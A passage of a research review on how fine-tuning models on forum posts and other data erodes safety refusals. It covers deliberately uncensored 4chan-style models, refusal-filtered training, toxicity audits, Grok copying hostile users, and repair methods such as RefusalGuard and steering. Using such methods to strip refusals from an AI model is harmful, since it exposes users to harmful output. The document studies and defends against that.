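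The leaderboard's methods have changed over time, which makes scores from different years hard to compare. *Next Leaderboard Update Plans* describes a manual process for prompting models and a plan to automate it. It also proposes adding more questions unrelated to censorship, to make the intelligence ranking more accurate, and a separate check of how willing models are with and without an instruction to be uncensored.

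The developer's other evidence is two trick questions: how a man without limbs washes his hands, and whether someone should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The 70B model got both right on the first try, while the developer says the starting model could not. The 32B version, trained on the same data, never got both right, so the data alone can't explain the success. There is even less evidence for the 8B model. AI-Radar reported that it outperformed the NVIDIA model it came from and that its political leanings had changed, but gave no scores.

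The 32B model is the most relevant to erosion. The card for SicariusSicariiStuff's *Assistant_Pepe_32B* (2026) lists Qwen3-32B as the starting model, but the 70B card lists Qwen 2.5 instead, so the starting model is uncertain. The developer complains of having to push very hard to remove the assistant manner and the habit of reasoning, which suggests that the starting model was aligned rather than a base model. The developer gives the 32B model 7.5 out of 10, the lowest rating of the three. Some of Qwen's refusals may have survived, but the rating can't confirm this because its scale is undefined.

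| Model | Starting model | Community text | Published measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan | GPT-J 6B, a base model | /pol/, 2016–2019 | General ability and TruthfulQA |
| Yotsuba | Qwen 2.5 7B, apparently the base model | /pol/, same source | General ability, bias and ethics |
| GPT4chan 8B and 24B | Llama 3.1 and Mistral base models | Other 4chan boards, mostly 2023 | None |
| Assistant_Pepe 8B | A model with its refusals removed | 4chan and other data | Self-rating of 8.8 |
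| Assistant_Pepe 70B | Llama 3.1 70B, base or Instruct | 4chan and other data | UGI scores and self-rating of 9.5 |
| Assistant_Pepe 32B | Probably Qwen3-32B, an aligned model | Same data as the 70B | UGI score and self-rating of 7.5 |

A before-and-after test of the 32B model would still have a serious confound. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey that counted 3,471 deliberately uncensored models on Hugging Face, reports that this developer has worked since January 2024 with refusal-filtered fine-tuning, which is training on examples from which refusals have been removed. If Assistant_Pepe 32B refused less than Qwen3-32B, the filtering could be responsible, and the 4chan posts might have contributed nothing.

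### Toxicity in popular fine-tuned models

Researchers have tested other hobbyists' models more systematically, though not ones made to imitate a forum. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) examined six small aligned models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. They compared each with its base model where one was available, with a copy they fine-tuned on Dolly using LoRA, and with two popular variants by independent developers. The variants were downloaded more than 60,000 times in total in the previous month.

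Every model received 2,400 prompts. One thousand were random openings from a collection of web text, another thousand were openings that an automatic tool had rated severely toxic, and the remaining 400 concerned race, gender, age or religion. Each model wrote up to 50 tokens per prompt, and a continuation counted as toxic if a classifier scored it above 0.5 for abuse aimed at a group. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations.

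| Model family | Base model | Aligned release | After Dolly | Independent developers' variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 10.0 (uncensored), 6.0 (Guanaco) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 5.5 (Chinese), 4.0 (German) |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 | 2.4 (customer support), 6.7 (Orca) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 0.8 (abliterated), 0.4 (EZO-Common) |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5 | 6.6 | 10.0 (Moxoff), 3.9 (Alpaca-style) |
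| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9 | 6.4 | 4.8 (Italian), 3.6 (Japanese) |

Eight of the twelve variants were more toxic than the aligned model they came from, and four were less toxic. Many of the differences are too small to be meaningful. For the Chinese and German variants of Llama 3.1, Hawkins and colleagues could not distinguish the overall change from zero. But on the severely toxic openings, the Chinese variant was credibly worse than Meta's release (10.2% against 7.2%), and the German variant was credibly better (5.7%).

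The developers' intentions were a poor guide to how toxic their models became. The uncensored Llama 2 was among the most toxic models in the study, but the abliterated Gemma, whose maker had also set out to reduce refusals, hardly differed from Google's release. A model can stop refusing requests without becoming more toxic. None of the twelve variants had safety evaluation results in its Hugging Face documentation, so people downloading them could not have learned there whether a model had become more or less toxic.

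The largest rise in the study came from fine-tuning on Dolly, a harmless dataset, which took Gemma-2B's toxicity rate from 1.1% to 8.8%. No independent developer's variant rose as much above its aligned release. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may make a model forget its safety training, or that the model may be learning from the new data. If it is forgetting, its toxicity should return towards the base model's rate. If it is learning from the new data, different models should end up at similar rates after training on the same dataset.

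Their own figures fit the second explanation somewhat better. The aligned models started between 0.6% and 6.3%, and after fine-tuning on Dolly they were all between 5.8% and 8.8%. Gemma-2B ended well above its base model's 5.0%, while Llama 2 stayed far below its base model's 9.2%. But these figures come from a single dataset and one training run per model, and two of the six models have no public base model for comparison.

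The study measures toxicity, so it is indirect evidence about refusals. The classifier looks for abuse of groups, so a model that politely explains how to make a poison would pass, and one that swears at the user might pass too. The prompts were also in English, although some variants were trained in other languages. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-4B-IT complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after fine-tuning on harmless Portuguese text. A test in English could miss much of the damage in a model trained on a Brazilian forum.

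### A newer audit that tests harmful requests

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) directly tested whether public fine-tunes of two small models complied with harmful requests. They compared each fine-tune with the aligned release from the same family on five safety benchmarks. Safety scores were 4.9 points lower on average in the Llama-3.2-1B group, but the Qwen3-1.7B group showed no average drop.

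The Llama average overstates the effect of fine-tuning because its eight models include Meta's base model, which was never fine-tuned and scored 17.5 points below the aligned release. The other seven scored an average of 3.1 points below the aligned release. One of those lost 14.2 points, five lost between 1 and 6, and one became 6.2 points safer.

Han and Takahashi chose models with informative documentation and deliberately included some designed to be unsafe, so the average is not an estimate for public models in general. The tasks they list include coding, function-calling and cybersecurity, but not imitating a community. Still, the spread agrees with what Hawkins and colleagues found for toxicity. A user can infer little about a model's safety from the fact that it has been fine-tuned, and has to test the particular copy.

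### What released models add to experiments

Experiments usually start from an aligned model because researchers want to see what it loses. The 4chan models show that people who want an unfiltered voice often start with a base model or one already stripped of refusals. For users of those bots, the absence of safety training may matter more than its erosion. Released models also show how heavily people are willing to fine-tune a model to get a convincing voice, and the lighter training in some experiments may not produce one.

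We can't tell what caused a finished model's behaviour just by observing it. The developer may have combined forum posts with answers filtered to remove refusals, merged in another model, or released whichever of several attempts refused least. Popular models are also not typical, since people may download a model because it refuses less. Usually only one training run of each model is available, and repeated runs on the same data can differ by nine or ten percentage points.

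In a 2026 anecdote, the blogger morlockelloi describes a group that fine-tuned a frontier model on several years of private messages between two people. The model imitated one of them well, but the group found it "far less 'aligned'" than the original and guessed that spontaneous conversation had overridden the safety training. The post gives no figures, test prompts or model name. Fine-tuning on harmless instruction data can also weaken refusals, so without a control the group could not tell whether the effect was specific to the messages.

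A Discord model described at the beginning of this report would make a better test, because its maker started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a publicly available aligned model. A researcher with the original data and settings could test both that model and the Discord model, and train a control on polite text.

### Hostility that comes from the conversation

A chatbot can also sound like a hostile forum because of what people have just written to it. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GROKSET*, studied Grok, the chatbot that answers users publicly on X. They collected 182,707 conversations from March to early October 2025, with about 1.1 million posts by users and Grok in total, and screened Grok's replies with an automatic toxicity classifier.

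The classifier flagged 366 replies, or 0.09% of the total. Of these, 150 were obscene, 117 generally toxic, 63 insulting and 36 sexually explicit. It flagged no threats or attacks on people's identity. Three annotators then read all 366 to see what had led to them, and found that toxic replies rarely came unprompted. Some users had asked Grok to play a character. One, for example, wanted a message about floods in Nepal translated with curse words in the style of Snoop Dogg. In other cases Grok copied the user's tone. After one user swore at it and used a slur, it correctly explained why a dead animal's feet move in boiling water, swearing throughout.

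Migliarini and colleagues describe this as shallow alignment, but they found no reply in which Grok complied with a direct request for something like bomb-making instructions. Most of what they document is a change of style, and the boiling-water answer was accurate and harmless apart from its language. They regard 0.09% as a lower bound because X may have removed the worst replies before they collected the data. But their sample may over-represent heated discussions, which would make the measured rate too high. They had no second version of Grok for comparison, so they can't say how much its training made it likely to copy a hostile user.

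The same thing could easily happen to a forum-trained bot on a Discord server, where almost every message in its context is in the community's voice. To separate the effect of the training from that of the conversation, a tester could send the same questions to the original and fine-tuned models, first in an empty conversation and then after a few hostile messages. If both models turn abusive only after the hostile messages, the abuse comes largely from the conversation.

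## Tests of prevention and repair

Someone who wants a model to sound like a forum and still refuse harmful requests can change the posts it is trained on, change the training method, or repair the model afterwards. A successful remedy is also evidence about what went wrong. For example, if a model keeps refusing when training can't move its internal state along the refusal direction, movement along that direction probably contributed to the damage. The remedy also has to preserve the forum style, but only one of the studies below measured whether an intended style survived.

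### Filtering the posts

An obvious precaution is to remove harmful posts before training. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested how much this helps. They ran five moderation tools on 1,500 harmful questions with harmful answers. GPT-4o caught the most, 1,108, while OpenAI's moderation service caught 602. The researchers then planted harmful questions in five ordinary datasets, such as one for writing database queries, and fine-tuned five aligned models on each with a form of LoRA. The table averages their published results over the 25 combinations of model and dataset.

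| Harmful questions in the training data | Average rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| 100 chosen at random | 23.9% |
| The 392 that GPT-4o missed | 30.8% |
| All 1,500 | 56.8% |

The best filter removed 74% of the harmful questions but prevented only half of the damage. When the fine-tuning data included the 392 questions the filter missed, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 11.9% of test questions on average, compared with 48.7% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. A filter would probably miss more on a forum, where dangerous advice and jokes can be hard to tell apart.

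Content filters also do nothing about harmless text that weakens refusals. In the tweet experiment by Xing and colleagues, choosing thoughtful posts over clickbait barely changed Llama's risk score, while choosing long posts over short ones lowered it sharply. Filtering by length is therefore more promising, at least for that model, but it would remove most of what gives a chat server its distinctive voice. OpenAI's researchers reduced incoherence and misalignment by having GPT-4o lightly rewrite human answers, but having a model rewrite forum posts would also remove some of the voice the developer wants the fine-tuned model to learn.

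### Limiting what training can change

A developer can instead keep the posts and restrict the training. Guo and colleagues compared ordinary training of all the weights with LoRA and with adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM). Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights. Sharpness-aware training lowers the worst loss nearby,

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L_{\text{ft}}(\theta+\epsilon)$$

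where $\epsilon$ is a small nudge to the weights and $\rho$ limits its size. The training therefore favours weights at which small changes make little difference. ASAM also scales the nudges to the size of each weight. Guo and colleagues expected both methods to protect the fragile step from recognising harm to refusing. The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI after training on Alpaca.

| Starting model | Examples | All weights | ASAM | LoRA |
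|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, as released | 100 | 75.4% | 63.3% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1, as released | 5,000 | 71.2% | 68.5% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 10,000 extra refusals | 100 | 59.6% | 42.1% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 10,000 extra refusals | 5,000 | 67.6% | 49.4% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5, as released | 100 | 63.6% | 32.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5, as released | 5,000 | 57.9% | 60.3% | 9.1% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that both methods control the damage from 100 examples but fail to stop it from building up over 5,000. That conclusion fits LoRA in Llama, although LoRA did less damage than ordinary training in every comparison. LoRA also preserved general ability. After 5,000 examples, the released Llama scored 65.3% on the MMLU exam with LoRA and 28.0% without it. ASAM helped Llama only modestly even with 100 examples, and with 5,000 it did not protect the released Qwen.

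ASAM's poor results are weak evidence against the idea that refusals depend on a few sensitive directions. The method searches for weights at which small changes have little effect on the loss on Alpaca, but the same changes could still have a large effect on refusals.

Kim and colleagues found that gentler training settings protected refusals in their experiments with Alpaca and Dolly. But Xing and colleagues, who used real tweets, report that smaller learning rates did not eliminate the overall decline, which includes reasoning and handling of long texts as well as safety.

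### Protecting the refusal directions

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, restrict the direction of the change instead of its size. They freeze the model's weights and train small edits to its internal states. Before training, they find the few directions in the aligned model's activity that are associated with refusing. The training then minimises

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\big\|P_{\text{ref}}(\tilde h - h)\big\|^2$$

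where $h$ is an internal state before the edit, $\tilde h$ is the same state after it, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions. The penalty, averaged over the edited tokens, leaves the model free to change in every other direction. A larger $\lambda$ protects the refusal directions more strictly.

Most of their tests use ten harmful training examples, but they also trained on harmless data. The table shows attack success on AdvBench and accuracy on the task the model was learning.

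| Training data | Model | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, RefusalGuard | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Gemma-2-2B | 42.0% | 5.0% | 78.0% | 74.3% |
| School maths | Llama 3.1 8B | 36.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Medical questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 35.0% | 4.0% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| General instructions | Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% | 4.8% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

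LoRA did unusually heavy damage to refusals in these tests. Wang and colleagues' LoRA run on school maths hardly weakened a smaller Llama's refusals, and in cases like that RefusalGuard has little to prevent. A better test of the mechanism is to train the same kind of edits with and without the penalty. In Llama, attack success rose from 7% to 41% with no penalty, to 12% with $\lambda$ at 0.1, and not at all with $\lambda$ at 0.5. The usefulness score fell from 0.781 without the penalty to 0.749 with the strictest one. This is good evidence that movement along those directions causes much of the safety loss, since only the penalty differs between the versions.

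The accuracy loss of two to four points is small for maths, but it may be a poor guide to how much the method would interfere with learning a forum's voice. An aligned model usually refuses in a formal, apologetic manner. If its refusal directions partly encode that manner, protecting them would prevent some of the change in style that a forum bot's maker wants. Researchers could measure this effect by training on forum posts at several values of $\lambda$ and having community members rate the results.

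### Preventative steering

Unlike RefusalGuard, which targets refusals, preventative steering targets the character a model might pick up. It uses a persona vector, an internal direction for a trait such as flattery. The simplest use of such a vector is to subtract it while the model writes. In preventative steering, the developer instead adds it during fine-tuning, so that each internal state $h$ in one layer becomes $h + cv$, where $v$ is the vector and $c$ sets the strength. Because the added vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights. The developer stops adding the vector when training ends, which should weaken the trait.

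The method had done well in earlier tests because it preserved exam scores. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested how it affects refusals. They trained one Llama and two Qwen models on data that teaches either sycophancy or hallucination (making things up), and raised $c$ from 0 to 3.

For hallucination, the attack success rate on the HarmBench test fell from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 91.2% to 6.3% in Qwen2.5 14B. Hallucination itself was much harder to suppress, and its score was at least 70% in every model at the highest strength. MMLU scores varied by no more than about five points. Qwen2.5 14B still complied with 37% to 43% of the unsafe requests in XSTest, a different set, so the improvement did not cover every kind of request.

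Steering against sycophancy had mixed effects. Llama's attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while its compliance on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. The larger Qwen's attack success rate on HarmBench was unchanged at 48%, but its compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Much of the benefit in the hallucination runs probably came from undoing damage from the training data. Without steering, the models trained on hallucination data had far higher attack success rates than those trained on sycophancy data, for example 61% against 8% in Llama. One possible reason is that a model trained to make things up learns to answer where it used to admit ignorance, and so also answers more harmful requests. The added vector might then counteract that habit along with the trait. This would fit the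 explanation that fine-tuning causes a general shift from refusing to answering, but Tang and colleagues did not test it, and each of their results comes from a single run.

They also did not test a crude or hostile voice. In principle, a developer could add a direction for contempt while training on forum posts, hoping that the model would learn the slang without the contempt. Success would depend on how well the model separates the two, and the profanity experiment suggests that some models associate them strongly.

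### Training for warmth

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that training a model to be kind is often unsafe, which suggests that crude language isn't the main danger. In their first experiment, they trained four models on 1,431 examples from each of several collections of emotionally supportive conversation. Training on one collection, EmpatheticDialogues, raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 40.0% to 75.0% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 59.7% to 88.3% in Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 36.7% to 59.0% in SmolLM3-3B.

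They suspected that such conversations teach a model to combine warmth with agreement, because the people in them rarely push back. To break this link, they wanted training conversations in which the user is low in agreeableness (blunt, sceptical and hard to please), while the assistant stays warm and calms the situation down.

For a controlled comparison, GPT-4o rewrote about 3,000 exchanges in three ways. The exchanges came from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The table shows how many of 300 harmful requests each model answered without a stock refusal phrase.

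| Model | Before training | Warm replies | Blunt users, original replies | Blunt users, warm and calming replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 38.0% | 51.7% | 18.0% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 49.0% | 35.7% | 41.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 60.7% | 36.0% | 32.3% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7% | 56.3% | 22.3% | 27.7% |

Training on warm replies weakened refusals in SmolLM3 and Qwen but strengthened them in Mistral and Llama. Llama complied with nearly everything at the start, so it had few refusals to lose, and almost any polite training data could have taught it to refuse more. Pairing blunt users with calming replies led to lower compliance rates than warm replies alone in all four models, but only Llama's difference was statistically significant after the researchers' correction. SmolLM3 and Qwen still complied slightly more often than before training.

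Qwen's results contradict the claim that the paired method helps every model on both safety tests. On a second set of 265 hostile prompts, Qwen gave harmful answers to 37.7% after the paired training and 32.1% after the plain warmth training. In a third experiment, on mental-health conversations, the paired method did better than plain warmth training in all four models, but Qwen's compliance still rose from 51.0% before training to 66.0% after it. Untrained Qwen had scored 40.3% in another experiment, so differences of a few points in this study mean little.

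Cheung and Yang also measured how well the models kept the intended warm voice. They scored warmth by how much more probability a small language model assigned to each answer after "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Training on blunt user messages with the original replies gave the lowest compliance in three of the four models, but warmth barely rose, and in two of them it fell. Using the calming replies restored the warmth. In Llama and Mistral, the paired method kept roughly half of the warmth gained from plain warmth training, and in Qwen it produced a larger gain than plain warmth training did.

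GPT-4o wrote the calming replies under instructions to refuse harmful requests when needed, so the data may contain refusals, and the method may work partly by mixing in safety examples. Such refusals can't explain the results with the original replies, which GPT-4o did not change. The phrase search counts any answer without a listed phrase as a failure, which may be why Qwen started at 40%, when Guo and colleagues measured 7.3% for the same model on similar requests with a judge that scored actual harm.

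The proposed mechanism has weaker support. Cheung and Yang measured how closely the models' internal directions for warmth and compliance aligned. They expected warmth training to keep the two aligned, but both kinds of training reduced the alignment in every model, including the two that plain warmth training made less safe.

The results still indicate that a gentle voice, like a crude one, can weaken refusals, perhaps because a sympathetic listener seldom says no. They also suggest that it matters who is rude. Rudeness in the user's turn did no harm here and may have helped, as long as the assistant was not rude in return. But when a developer turns a forum thread into training pairs, the assistant's answer to an insult is often another insult. A thread in which moderators calmly turn away hostile members would be closer to what Cheung and Yang tested.

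### Restoring refusals after training

Repairing a model can take surprisingly few safety examples. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, ten returned the attack success rate to 0% in both Llama and Qwen after training on 100 harmless examples, and fifty repaired the damage from 5,000. Thousands of extra refusals given before the harmless training had offered far less protection. A developer with a small number of safety examples should therefore save some for after fine-tuning.

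So few examples could hardly teach a model from scratch which requests are dangerous. This supports the view that fine-tuning leaves the recognition of harm intact but breaks its link to refusal. The repair barely changed most exam scores, though one Llama version lost 10.6 points on a reading test. The exams don't measure whether a repaired model also refuses harmless requests or still writes like a forum user.

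Yang and colleagues repair a model without new training examples of refusals. They run 256 harmful prompts through the original aligned model and the fine-tuned one, and measure how far the internal direction associated with harmful requests has shifted. They then identify which weights would reduce the shift if restored, and copy their values back from the original model. If this hurts performance on the new task too much, they undo some of the copying.

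Repair reduced the average rate of harmful answers across 125 fine-tuned models from 33.25% to 1.74% and lowered task performance by 2.93%. But 100 of those models had harmful questions planted in their training data. The 25 trained on clean data averaged only 4.7% before repair, so the overall drop mostly reflects recovery from contaminated data. The method also needs a score for the new task to decide which changes to undo. Database queries can be scored against right answers, but someone repairing a forum bot would first need a reliable way to score its voice.

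The method in *Safety Direction Adapter*, by Han and Takahashi, needs neither training nor the fine-tuned model's data. They subtract an aligned model's average internal state on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones, which gives a safety direction $v$. They then change selected weight matrices $W$ in any fine-tuned version of that model by

$$\Delta W = \lambda\,v\,(v^\top W)$$

This amplifies the part of the layer's output that lies along $v$. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the main setting used for small models, that part grows by a fifth. Finding the direction takes a minute or two on one graphics card, and a user can attach or remove the change like any LoRA add-on.

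The patch raised the safety scores of the public Llama-3.2-1B fine-tunes by 8.5 points on average, more than the 4.9 they had lost, with little effect on general ability or on refusals of harmless requests. Because the patch works by amplifying a signal that is still present, this result also suggests that the fine-tuned models had kept part of their safety training. The Qwen3-1.7B fine-tunes were harder to repair. They already refused too many harmless requests, and versions of the patch that improved safety tended to increase those refusals or reduce general ability. Han and Takahashi tested fixed prompts, so a determined attacker might still be able to bypass the restored safety training.

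These methods all repair weakened refusals, but broad misalignment responds to different data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's researchers reversed it by fine-tuning misaligned models on a few hundred harmless samples, which suggests that the helpful character had remained easy to restore. Yet in many other experiments, fine-tuning on harmless samples weakened refusals. A developer who fine-tunes a hostile forum bot on polite answers might remove the hostility but make the bot more willing to explain how to make a poison. The repaired model would need testing for both hostility and weakened refusals.

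### Why more tuning did not repair the tweet-trained model

Xing and colleagues had much less success with the Llama model they had trained on short, viral tweets. They increased the number of instruction examples that followed the tweets from 5,000 to about 50,000, the whole Alpaca dataset, which contains 4.8 times as many tokens as the tweets. In a separate test, they trained the model on up to 2.4 million tokens of clean web pages between the tweets and the instruction examples. The larger set of instruction examples helped more than the web pages, but neither brought the model back to its starting scores. The table compares the gaps before repair with the smallest gaps they report afterwards. The last column is calculated from the other two.

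| Test | Gap before repair | Gap after the best repair | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions with reasoning | 20.0 points | 17.3 points | 14% |
| Finding information in long texts | 22.9 points | 9.0 points | 61% |
| Risk score on AdvBench | 27.4 points | 17.4 points | 36% |

This seems to conflict with the ten examples that restored refusals in Guo and colleagues' models. A difference in what the two teams measured could explain only part of the conflict, even if refusals are easy to restore and abilities are not. The AdvBench score in the table measures responses to harmful requests, and it also stayed well above its starting level.

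The choice of repair data explains the difference better. Xing and colleagues chose general-purpose text not tailored to their tests, so they never tried a set of refusals. Alpaca is also the dataset that weakened refusals in most of the experiments on harmless data. The target was also low, since Alpaca had probably already weakened the starting model's refusals. Failing to reach even that level with Alpaca is weak evidence about what fifty safety examples would have done.

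Restoring a model's refusals may not restore its lost abilities. Guo and colleagues used safety examples to restore refusals in a Llama model trained on 5,000 Alpaca examples. The Alpaca training had lowered the model's MMLU score from 66.5% to 30.6%, and the safety examples raised it only to about 32.7%. If the tweet-trained model behaves similarly, training it on a few refusals would make it safer without improving its reasoning.

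Criticism from another model reversed part of the reasoning loss. When Xing and colleagues had the tweet-trained model criticise and revise its own answers to science questions, it made even more errors. After six rounds of criticism from GPT-4o-mini instead, it skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original model did. These rounds make answers slower and more expensive. The experiment tested reasoning, so it provides no evidence about refusals.

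Of the remedies described here, only Xing and colleagues' were tested on real community posts. Those remedies involve the choice of posts, smaller learning rates, more instruction data, clean web text and outside criticism. Cheung and Yang started with real users' messages to a chatbot, which GPT-4o then rewrote. The tests of LoRA, ASAM, RefusalGuard and weight restoration used instruction or task data, with or without planted harm. Preventative steering was tested on data made to teach a trait, and the Safety Direction Adapter on public models for tasks such as coding.

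The cheapest untried combination is fine-tuning a model on forum posts with LoRA, then on a few dozen safety examples. Xiao and colleagues found that a model complied most readily when harmful requests shared the style of its training data, so some of the requests in those examples should use the forum's slang. The refusals could use it too, because a bot that drops its persona and apologises formally whenever a request is dangerous would be safe, but its maker might be tempted to remove that behaviour with further training.
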